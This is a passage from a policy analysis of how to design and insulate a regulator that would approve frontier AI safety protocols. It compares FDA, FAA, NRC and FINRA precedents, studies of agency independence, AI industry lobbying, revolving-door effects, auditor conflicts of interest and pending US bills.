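The agencies' legal form explains little of what happened. The FDA and the FAA have almost the same form, but outsiders could reconstruct the FDA's Plan B and vaccine decisions in detail, while it took two crashes and a congressional investigation to expose the FAA's decisions on the 737 MAX. A passenger group later sued for the technical documents behind the MAX's return to service, but in 2023 an appeals court let the FAA withhold them. For-cause protection may have helped the NRC before 2025, but it did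 not prevent Hanson's removal.

Separating regulation from promotion helps, but the benefit can wear off. The FAA had lost most of its duty to promote aviation more than 20 years before the 737 MAX crashes, but its managers had worked closely with one manufacturer for so long that they sympathized with it anyway. Japan is the strongest case for separation, because its old nuclear regulator answered to the ministry that wanted reactors to run. The US and UK AI institutes also work close to officials whose job is to promote AI.

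Court review protects people who want a product approved better than people the product might harm. The Plan B petitioners could show that the FDA was denying them a medicine. But when anti-abortion doctors challenged FDA rules that made an abortion pill easier to get, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that they had no right to sue, because the rules did not injure them. A year later the court rejected Texas's challenge to a license for storing nuclear waste, because the state had not been a formal party to the NRC's proceedings. Somebody who feared that an AI model might help terrorists would also have trouble showing an injury, since the danger is spread over everyone and may never occur.

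### Few developers and unsettled standards

The FDA deals with hundreds of companies and can refuse one of them without threatening the supply of medicines. An AI approver would be closer to the FAA, whose largest applicant is the only American manufacturer of large airliners. When an agency regulates a handful of companies, its staff get to know the same people over many years, and every refusal becomes a national event and attracts a president's attention. But having so few applicants also makes it feasible to check each protocol thoroughly. An AI approver could probably avoid delegating its judgments to the developers' employees if it could pay enough to hire people who understand the models.

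If a legislature wants outside help, the 737 MAX case suggests that the approver should choose the checkers, and that the checkers should be able to report to it without going through the developer's managers. The same two rules should apply to IVOs, even though they would be separate companies, unlike the Boeing employees who checked the MAX.

Court review would be weaker for AI because its standards are unsettled. Korman could hold the FDA to its own policies because the agency had applied them to many earlier medicines. An AI approver would have no such history in its first years, so a judge would struggle to tell political interference from an honest change of mind about a difficult test. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the approver to publish its criteria before it accepts the first protocol and to explain any departure from them. The approver and each developer could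 also agree, before training starts, on the tests a model must pass. The dispute over Moderna's trial shows that such agreements can break down, but publishing the agreement would have shown immediately which side had changed its position.

AI developers also release new models every few months, whereas a reactor design may stay in use for decades. An 18-month review is therefore tolerable for a reactor, and the UK nuclear regulator can return to the same plant year after year. For AI, a court victory after twelve years, or even after one, would come too late to stop a dangerous release. Courts can suspend a decision within days, but only if the evidence is ready. It would therefore help to copy the steps that made the Plan B and vaccine overrides visible. The specialists would finish their review, anyone who overruled them would sign a written explanation, and the approver would publish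 both before the model went on sale.

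## Statistical studies: do legally independent agencies act independently?

A few famous disputes may give a misleading picture of how regulators usually fare, so political scientists have scored the legal protection of hundreds of agencies and checked whether the better-protected ones behave differently. In Western Europe, heads of well-protected agencies tend to keep their jobs somewhat longer, but they are also much more likely to be allies of the government that appointed them. In the United States, officials' own accounts suggest that who can review an agency's decisions matters more than who can dismiss its leaders.

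### Scoring a statute

*Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi 2002) introduced the index of legal independence on which many later European studies build. Gilardi asked 21 questions about each agency's legal position and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The five groups of questions cover the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organization, and its regulatory powers. Each group counts for a fifth of the total, which Gilardi chose as the simplest weighting while acknowledging that any choice would be arbitrary.

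The table below applies eight of his questions, in four equally weighted groups, to the US institute and to an imaginary AI commission. The president appoints the commission's members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and Congress and the industry both fund it.

| Group | Question | US institute | Commission with for-cause protection | Same commission without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
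| Leaders | How long is the term? | No fixed term: 0.00 | Five years: 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leaders | Who appoints them? | The department: 0.00 | President and Senate: 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leaders | When can they be dismissed? | At will: 0.00 | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 | At will: 0.00 |
| Relations with government | Does the law call the body independent? | No: 0.00 | Yes: 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relations with government | Who, apart from a court, can overturn its decisions? | The government: 0.00 | Nobody: 1.00 | 1.00 |
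| Money and organization | Who pays? | The government: 0.00 | Government and industry: 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Money and organization | Who decides its internal structure? | The government: 0.00 | The commission: 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Powers | Who regulates? | It only advises: 0.00 | The commission alone: 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **0.00** | **0.86** | **0.80** |

With protection, the commission's group averages are 0.67, 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, for an overall score of 0.86. The institute scores zero, as does a ministry that regulates an industry directly.

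Removing for-cause protection, as *Slaughter* did for US commissions, lowers the score by only 0.06, because dismissal is one question among many. But Justice Sotomayor argued that the other protections depend on this one. If the president can end a five-year term at will, the term scores 0.20 on Gilardi's scale instead of 0.60. If he can also get a decision reversed by threatening to fire the members, the score for overturning decisions falls to zero, and the total is then 0.64. Adding up separate answers can therefore make a commission look considerably more independent than it is.

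Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, criticized such indices on other grounds and used data on 175 agencies worldwide to estimate the weights statistically. A question counts for more if it separates well-protected agencies from the rest. Rules against holding another government post were far more informative than rules on dismissal, and the source of an agency's money barely counted. Because these weights reflect which protections tend to appear together in statutes, a legislature can't use them to work out which protection would stop a determined minister.

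Gilardi's scores also show that governments protect some kinds of regulator better than others. In the seven European countries he studied, separate electricity regulators scored between 0.46 and 0.75, while separate food safety regulators scored between 0.37 and 0.48. Three of the seven governments kept food safety in a ministry. A body that approved AI safety protocols would also be a safety regulator, so a government that protected it strongly would depart from this pattern.

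### What happens to agency heads

Researchers can't observe ministers' private conversations with regulators, so Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied the careers of agency heads. They traced 321 chief executives of 87 regulators in 17 West European countries and calculated two figures for each regulator. The first was turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years a head stayed. The second was the share of changes of government that were followed by a new agency head within six months. They combined the two and treated low figures as a sign of actual independence.

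Hanretty and Koop found that agency heads had more secure jobs where the law gave agencies more independence, after controlling for the rule of law in each country and the number of veto players (politicians or parties whose consent a government needs before it can act). An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. In their model, moving from the weakest statute to the strongest reduced the share of government changes that brought a new agency head by about 18 percentage points.

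The rule of law had roughly twice as large an effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that making Greece's financial regulator as independent as Germany's would require Greece to become as law-abiding as Norway and also adopt one of the three most protective statutes in the sample.

The finding about statutes is fragile. Before any adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months instead of six, the effect of formal independence was just short of statistically significant, even by a lenient test.

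The near-zero raw correlation suggests a bias that makes statutes look less effective than they are. Gilardi found that countries with few veto players gave their regulators more formal independence, perhaps because their promises were otherwise hard to believe. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in such countries had less independence in practice. Together these tendencies could hide a real benefit of strong statutes. One might expect some bias in the other direction, because countries that respect the law may both grant more legal protection and interfere less. Unmeasured differences, such as administrative traditions, could distort the result either way.

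Governments seldom fired anybody outright. Most often they declined to renew a term. Portugal's government did this to Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he quarreled with ministers over his tough treatment of formerly state-owned utilities. For an AI approver, a single nonrenewable term would remove this form of pressure, though members could still think about their next job. *Slaughter* doesn't prevent Congress from requiring such a term.

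### Who gets the job

An agency head may serve a full term undisturbed because the government appointed an ally. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined 684 senior appointments to regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted people as government allies if, for example, they belonged to a governing party, had worked for its politicians or had stood for election as its candidate.

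Allies got 14% of the posts in the least protected fifth of his sample and 35% in the most protected fifth. After he allowed for country, agency size and other differences, the estimated chance of an ally getting the post rose from 3% at the bottom of the scale to between 26% and 28% at the top. The odds of an ally being appointed were also nearly three times as high for chief executive posts as for other senior posts. He argues that politicians who can't give an agency orders try to choose a leader who will do what they want without being told.

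Party ties don't make somebody obedient, and the share of appointees who were government allies varied from half in Austria to none in Denmark and Finland. Still, the result shows a weakness in using careers to measure independence. An ally who completes a long term without displeasing the minister counts as independent on Hanretty and Koop's measure.

Legal protection matters more after the government changes. *Credibility vs. Control* (Ennser-Jedenastik) found that strong statutes help agency heads with ties to opposition parties stay in office, while such ties tend to shorten careers at weakly protected agencies. A new government may therefore have to work for several years with agency heads tied to its predecessor. This slows policy change, as the theory of staggered terms predicts, but it doesn't make the agency neutral. *The independence of regulatory authorities* concludes that formal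 independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

### American agencies

*What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013), a working paper that preceded the published Selin (2015), records 50 legal features of 321 US federal agencies and gives each agency two scores. One measures limits on choosing and removing the agency's leaders. The other measures limits on political review, based on features such as whether the White House budget office checks the agency's draft rules, whether the agency can go to court without the Justice Department, and whether it has its own income. The average agency scores about zero on each, and one point is roughly one standard deviation.

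| Agency | Limits on choosing and removing leaders | Limits on political review |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |

These scores describe the law in 2013. The US institute did not exist then, but most bureaus without their own statute scored lower than NIST, the institute's parent body. The FAA had about as much protection from political review as the nuclear commission, but this did not protect it from Boeing's influence. The FAA's head had very little protection.

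Selin then used a survey from 2007 and 2008 in which federal executives rated the White House's influence on their agency's decisions from 0 to 4. Across 86 agencies, ratings were about 0.26 points lower for each extra point of protection from review. Limits on choosing and removing agency leaders made no detectable difference. She warns that executives may not notice any influence when the president has already put his own people in charge, so the survey may understate the effect of those limits.

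If protection from review matters most, US commissions lost an important part of their independence well before *Slaughter*, when Trump's February 2025 order required them to submit draft rules to the White House for review. AEI's *the sad myth of independent agencies* argues that this may improve decisions, because commissions had often neglected economic analysis. That may well be true for ordinary rules, but the White House would also review an AI commission's standard for protocols.

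In her dissertation, *Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure*, Selin found that agencies insulated from political review are less likely to meet statutory deadlines. This drawback would matter to developers waiting to release a model and to anyone waiting for the approver to act against a dangerous one.

### Party balance

In *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, Devins and Lewis (2008) argue that polarization has changed how commissions work if neither party is allowed more than a bare majority of the seats. When both parties were broad coalitions, a president could fill the other party's seats with people who agreed with him. As the parties moved apart, commissioners became more loyal to their own party. A commission may now resist a new president until his party has a majority, and then largely follow him.

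Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested part of this argument in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using political donations to estimate commissioners' views. They found that members in the other party's seats differed ideologically from the presidents who appointed them, and that the difference grew as the parties became more uniform. The rule tends to produce committed opponents, who aren't necessarily neutral experts. An opponent on an AI commission could still publish a dissent and tell Congress what the majority had ignored, unless the president dismissed them first.

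Surveys of 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives, taken under two very different administrations, suggest that commissions' staggered terms, for-cause protection and party balance neither make them more expert nor shield them from the president. In Selin's older survey, however, executives at commissions rated White House influence about 0.4 points lower than executives at other agencies did. Both findings rest on officials' perceptions, and Selin's comes from a less polarized time.

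The dismissals of 2025 could provide a better test, because researchers can compare the same commissions before and after. They might check whether commissions became less willing to act against companies close to the president. But it will be hard to separate the effect of the dismissals from the effect of White House review, which began at almost the same time, or from the normal effect of a new president. Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, argues that political bargaining matters more than statutes or court rulings on dismissal. He points to the decline of congressional committees, which often worked across party lines, and the rise of party leaders. His essay doesn't measure commissions' decisions, but it suggests that an AI approver would need allies in Congress as well as a good statute.

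### Central banks and the quality of decisions

Central banks offer the best evidence on whether independence improves results, because governments publish inflation figures every month. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent central banks did not have visibly slower growth or higher unemployment, as the commitment argument implies.

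Critics doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank. In 1992, Alex Cukierman and his colleagues found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. Hanretty and Koop later used turnover as a measure in their study of regulators. Ennser-Jedenastik summarizes later research as showing that inflation tends to be lower where central banks are more independent, but that the result depends on the countries and years studied.

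Studies of the Federal Reserve examine political pressure directly. In a 2024 paper, Thomas Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Most contacts are innocent, so he identified pressure using Richard Nixon's well-documented effort to get the bank's chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would eventually raise prices by about 8% without any real gain in output. Burns had for-cause protection throughout. Francesco Bianchi and colleagues found that when Trump criticized the bank on Twitter in his first term, traders immediately expected lower interest rates, evidently because they thought legally protected officials might give way.

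No regular statistic like monthly inflation would show how well an AI approver was doing. If it approved ten models that each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of them did, in which case the approver would look like a good judge of risk. Researchers and voters would therefore struggle to tell a lenient approver from a careful one.

Competition authorities may be a closer comparison, since they also judge individual companies on technical evidence. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) compared the authorities in 30 countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. Authorities with more formal independence did better work. Staff and budgets also mattered, but formal accountability to politicians brought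 no similar benefit. However, specialists can read a competition ruling and judge its reasoning, which they could do for an AI approver only if it published its reasons and test results.

### What to expect from a new approver

No study covers a body that approves AI safety protocols, because no government has yet created one. The European results suggest that if Britain, for example, gave such a body strong legal protection, its head would be somewhat more likely to keep the job after a change of government, but ministers would also try harder to appoint an ally. The strictest rules should therefore cover appointments, perhaps by requiring expertise and using a selection panel that the minister doesn't choose.

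The head of a weakly protected body would be more likely to leave after an election, but might also be less partisan to begin with, because ministers who can rewrite a body's remit have less need of a loyal director. The UK institute's leadership under both Conservative and Labour governments is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

A US federal approver could no longer have for-cause protection, but Congress could still give it its own income and the right to go to court without the Justice Department. Selin's results suggest that these protections are more valuable than for-cause protection. However, her survey dates from a time when presidents rarely fired commissioners, so it can't show whether the same protections would work for members who know they could be fired at any time.

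All of these studies also average over many routine decisions. A telecoms regulator might make hundreds of rulings a year that no president hears about, whereas an AI approver might make a dozen, several of them worth billions of dollars. A government could interfere in the only one of those twelve decisions that mattered, and the approver would still look highly independent in the statistics.

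## Evidence on industry influence

AI companies spend more on lobbying the US government than the government spends on its institute for testing their models, but lobbying totals are a poor measure of influence. Better evidence comes from the text of laws before and after companies asked for changes, and from the decisions of officials who later went to work for the industry they regulated.

### Lobbying and election money

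In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes the Financial Times's reading of the official filings. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years. Together the four companies spent a little over $17 million in six months, while the US institute receives $10 million a year. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia.

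Lobbying spending by the major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Both figures overstate spending on frontier AI lobbying, because the older technology companies also lobby on privacy, competition and children's safety.

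In the European Union, companies that lobby estimate their own yearly spending in a public register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, added up the digital industry's entries in October 2025 and got €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. Britain has no comparable figure. Its law requires consultant lobbyists to name their clients, but nobody has to report what they spend, and a company's own lobbyists don't have to register.

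Election spending in the US is much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Meta committed about $65 million to groups of its own that focus on state elections. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them.

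On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. It isn't independent of the industry either, because Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Stigler would have expected a large developer to back rules that burden its rivals, though Anthropic could simply believe the rules are good.

The better-funded side doesn't seem to have won. After the November election, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that industry groups had done poorly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that AI had decided few races. The spending could still make legislators hesitate to sponsor strict bills, but nobody has measured that effect.

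### Bills before and after lobbying

Industry influence is easiest to trace in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That July, Anthropic sent California lawmakers a public letter asking for specific amendments. In August the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, made major changes and said that several of them came from Anthropic.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | After |
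|---|---|---|
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division to receive developers' compliance certificates and issue guidance | No division; a board inside an existing agency took over some of its tasks |
| Penalties | The Attorney General could seek them before any harm had happened | Only after harm, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety |
| False certificates | Perjury, a crime | No perjury charge |

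Anthropic had asked lawmakers to remove the regulator, among other things. It argued that the science was too young for the state to prescribe precautions, and that the law should focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. That is a serious argument, and Wiener may have accepted it on its merits, so the amendments prove influence but not capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it, giving as his reason that it covered only the largest models.

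New York's RAISE Act lost a provision that would have mattered even more to a body approving safety protocols. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's, which could explain much of the change without any lobbying. The industry didn't get everything, because New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

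Outsiders can also compare the president's order of 2 June 2026 with a draft that Politico published. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the plan for a clearinghouse on cybersecurity flaws kept the same structure, but the review period, the part that would have delayed releases, shrank after the industry objected.

For-cause protection would not have prevented any of these changes, since lobbyists sought them before there was an official to protect.

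### What job moves do to decisions

In 1982 Braithwaite suspected that officials who were friendly to business did better in their careers. In 1992 he and Toni Makkai studied the question by surveying Australian nursing-home inspectors. They measured how far inspectors identified with the industry, how much they sympathized with the difficulty of meeting the standards, and how tough they were. These attitudes were largely separate, so an inspector could sympathize with a home's problems and still be strict with it. Having worked in the industry, or hoping to in the future, was only weakly and inconsistently linked to these attitudes. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the person, and that banning moves between regulator and industry would do more harm than good. However, the survey covered fewer than 200 inspectors and measured their attitudes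 rather than their decisions.

In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann examined patent decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often leave for firms that deal with the office. They compared how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms the examiners might have hoped to join, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the patents were weaker.

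A study of financial regulators, however, found evidence against industry influence. Ed deHaan and three colleagues followed the careers of 284 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had handled 336 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who left for law firms that defend companies against the SEC had on average been tougher than the others, by measures such as the damages they won and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers trying to please future employers would be expected to be gentler. The study did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

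Future employers reward different behavior in the two jobs. Firms that defend companies want to hire strong litigators, and court cases show publicly who they are. A patent examiner who approves a doubtful application does the applicant a favor that few outsiders will notice. The researchers could not assign careers at random in either study, so the people who left may have differed from the start in unobserved ways.

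A safety protocol reviewer's career incentives could depend on what the approver publishes. If it publishes signed technical reviews, finding a danger that the developer missed would greatly improve a young researcher's reputation. A reviewer gains no professional benefit from being strict if the approver publishes only the word "approved", and may lose a job offer.

### The shortage of independent experts

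Most people who can judge whether a safety protocol would work learned to do so at the companies that write these protocols. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the US institute under Biden, had worked at OpenAI, as had Jade Leung of the UK institute. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October, Rishi Sunak, who had founded the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

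None of this is evidence that any of them did a developer a favor. But an approver that refused to hire such people would have trouble understanding the documents it reviewed, and would depend even more on the developers' explanations. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a critique published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call people able to test frontier models the scarcest resource such a body would need. Nguyen knows the problem from serving as the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi from serving as the chief AI adviser at NIST.

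The size of AI developers' share grants creates a difficulty that nursing homes and patents did not have to the same degree. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At that value, a former employee who kept 0.001% of the company would own $20 million of stock. US law bars federal officials from decisions that affect their own finances, so a former employee who became one would have to sell the stock or step aside, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. An approver that oversees only a handful of developers can't easily do without its best reviewer when it reviews one of them.

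Cooling-off periods are the usual remedy for the risk that officials will favor companies that might later hire them. US law bars senior federal officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, although they may take a job with a company it regulates. The rule applies only above a certain salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal pay bunched just below that threshold. In the agencies with the most regulatory power, about a third of the regulators near the threshold seemed to give up roughly 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. The rule clearly matters to officials, so it could reduce industry influence, but it could also deter good candidates.

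British rules are looser. An advisory committee told Sunak not to lobby the government for his new employers until two years after he left office, but it could not enforce this advice, and the government abolished the committee in the same month the advice was given.

If an AI approver barred departing staff from joining any developer for a year, the ban would cover several generations of models. Continuing to pay their salaries during that year would make the ban fairer and deter fewer people from working for the approver. A ban on hiring people from developers would be much harder to justify, because the approver needs them.

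Higher pay would reduce the temptation but not remove it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) uses about $1 million a year as the benchmark for a good AI engineer and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Fifty such reviewers would cost $50 million a year, five times the US institute's budget, and a developer could still outbid the approver by offering shares. The UK institute has recruited leading specialists for less, so pay is not the only thing that attracts them.

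Disclosure is less burdensome and covers ordinary contact as well as job moves. American lobbying reports list a company's spending and the agencies it approached, but not the officials it contacted or what they were told. The call in which Amazon's chief executive raised Fable 5 with the Treasury Secretary would not appear as a separate entry. A statute could require the approver to log every contact with a developer and every job negotiation by its staff, and to publish the log with each decision.

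### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the SEC supervises it. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI.

Under Demis Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the process was shown to work, participation would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. A board of independent technical experts would review the models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The industry would fund the body, because talent and computing power are expensive, and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis told Axios he wanted it running "before year-end" (*Google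 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Unnamed sources in the report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said the new regulator would answer to the SEC and that banks and AI companies would help set its standards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's version, and *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) described support as growing. The companies had good reason to want something more predictable, because the government had just restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without clear rules, but support from every large developer is also a reason for some suspicion of the proposed approver.

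Nguyen and her co-authors do not reject the idea, but they compare its funding with that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they created, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A single AI body with compulsory membership would avoid part of this problem because developers could not switch to another body, but they could still leave during the voluntary phase.

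Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide funding by task. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining what counts as safe, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and access to their models for several years at a time, so that they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would supply the neutral funding, which is a serious gap.

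FINRA's main defense against its own members is a board with a public majority, which FINRA describes as 12 public seats and 10 industry seats. Nguyen and colleagues mention a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from public priorities. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The public safeguards date from a 1996 case in which the SEC found that traders had exercised undue influence over FINRA's predecessor. FINRA argues that the conflict behind the case ended when its predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market, and that SEC oversight and a majority-public audit committee would remain. The SEC may refuse. But if an AI body's public majority rested only on its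 bylaws, its members could ask for the same change once the scandal that prompted it had faded from memory. A legislature should therefore write the majority into the statute.

Thomas would give independent members two or three more seats than the industry, with staggered terms of more than four years. Each new independent member would need majority support from both groups. That should produce members whom developers respect, but it also lets developers veto anyone they fear. He proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, within limits set by statute. Developers couldn't withhold this levy to punish the body, although some of the largest suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, develop AI themselves.

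Membership rules can also favor incumbents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the White House kept its review framework private after meeting the leading companies in August. Thomas would let the supervising agency, not the members, decide which developers must join.

### Constitutional limits, and where the plan stands

After *Slaughter*, this model appeals to Thomas mainly because a president can't dismiss a private body's board. But courts don't let a private body use government power unless a government agency stays in charge. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Appeals courts have disagreed about a similar private regulator for horse racing, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider.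 That year it also upheld an arrangement in which a private company helps run a federal telephone subsidy, because the company only advises and the agency decides.

A private AI board's refusal to approve a model would therefore probably not take effect until government officials, whom the president can dismiss, had reviewed it. If Congress gave the supervising agency less control, the board would be more independent, but courts would be more likely to strike down the arrangement. The board could still publish its own finding, as a testing panel could, so the agency would have to overrule it openly.

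Others object to the model in any legal form. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), twenty organizations asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

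The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the plan has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord instead, and the vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Basu notes that the accord leaves room for later "laws or regulations". By early December, weeks before Hassabis's target date, nobody had set up the body.

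### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors hired under the accord have the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had, and IVOs would too if developers could choose among them. A state license keeps out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the competent ones, and the others would see that leniency wins business.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this effect can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured pollution at some factories to check the auditors' results. In the second year, it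 also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, in which plants chose their own auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

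A body that approves AI safety protocols could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a fund, the body would assign auditors at random, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. But few organizations can audit a frontier developer, so there might be only three or four to draw from, all of which may want other work from the same companies. Judging whether a safeguard is adequate is also harder to check than a smoke reading. Repeating the tests would catch an auditor who invented results, but not one who always gave the developer the benefit of the doubt.

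Winning political support for an independent body may be harder than designing one. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to new securities, so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

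## Bills and proposals: how each would place the approver

The main AI safety bills before Congress would all put the approver inside a cabinet department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. After *Slaughter*, sponsors can do little to limit dismissal. Congress can still use Senate confirmation, voting rules, fees, deadlines and publication requirements, but the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, despite its detailed procedures, uses only some of these.

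No AI safety bill has become law. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

### The proposals and their status

In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026): the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes earlier and rival proposals.

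| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would oversee developers | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act | The US institute, in the Commerce Department | No power to block; private auditors report to the institute |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce | The commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
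| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
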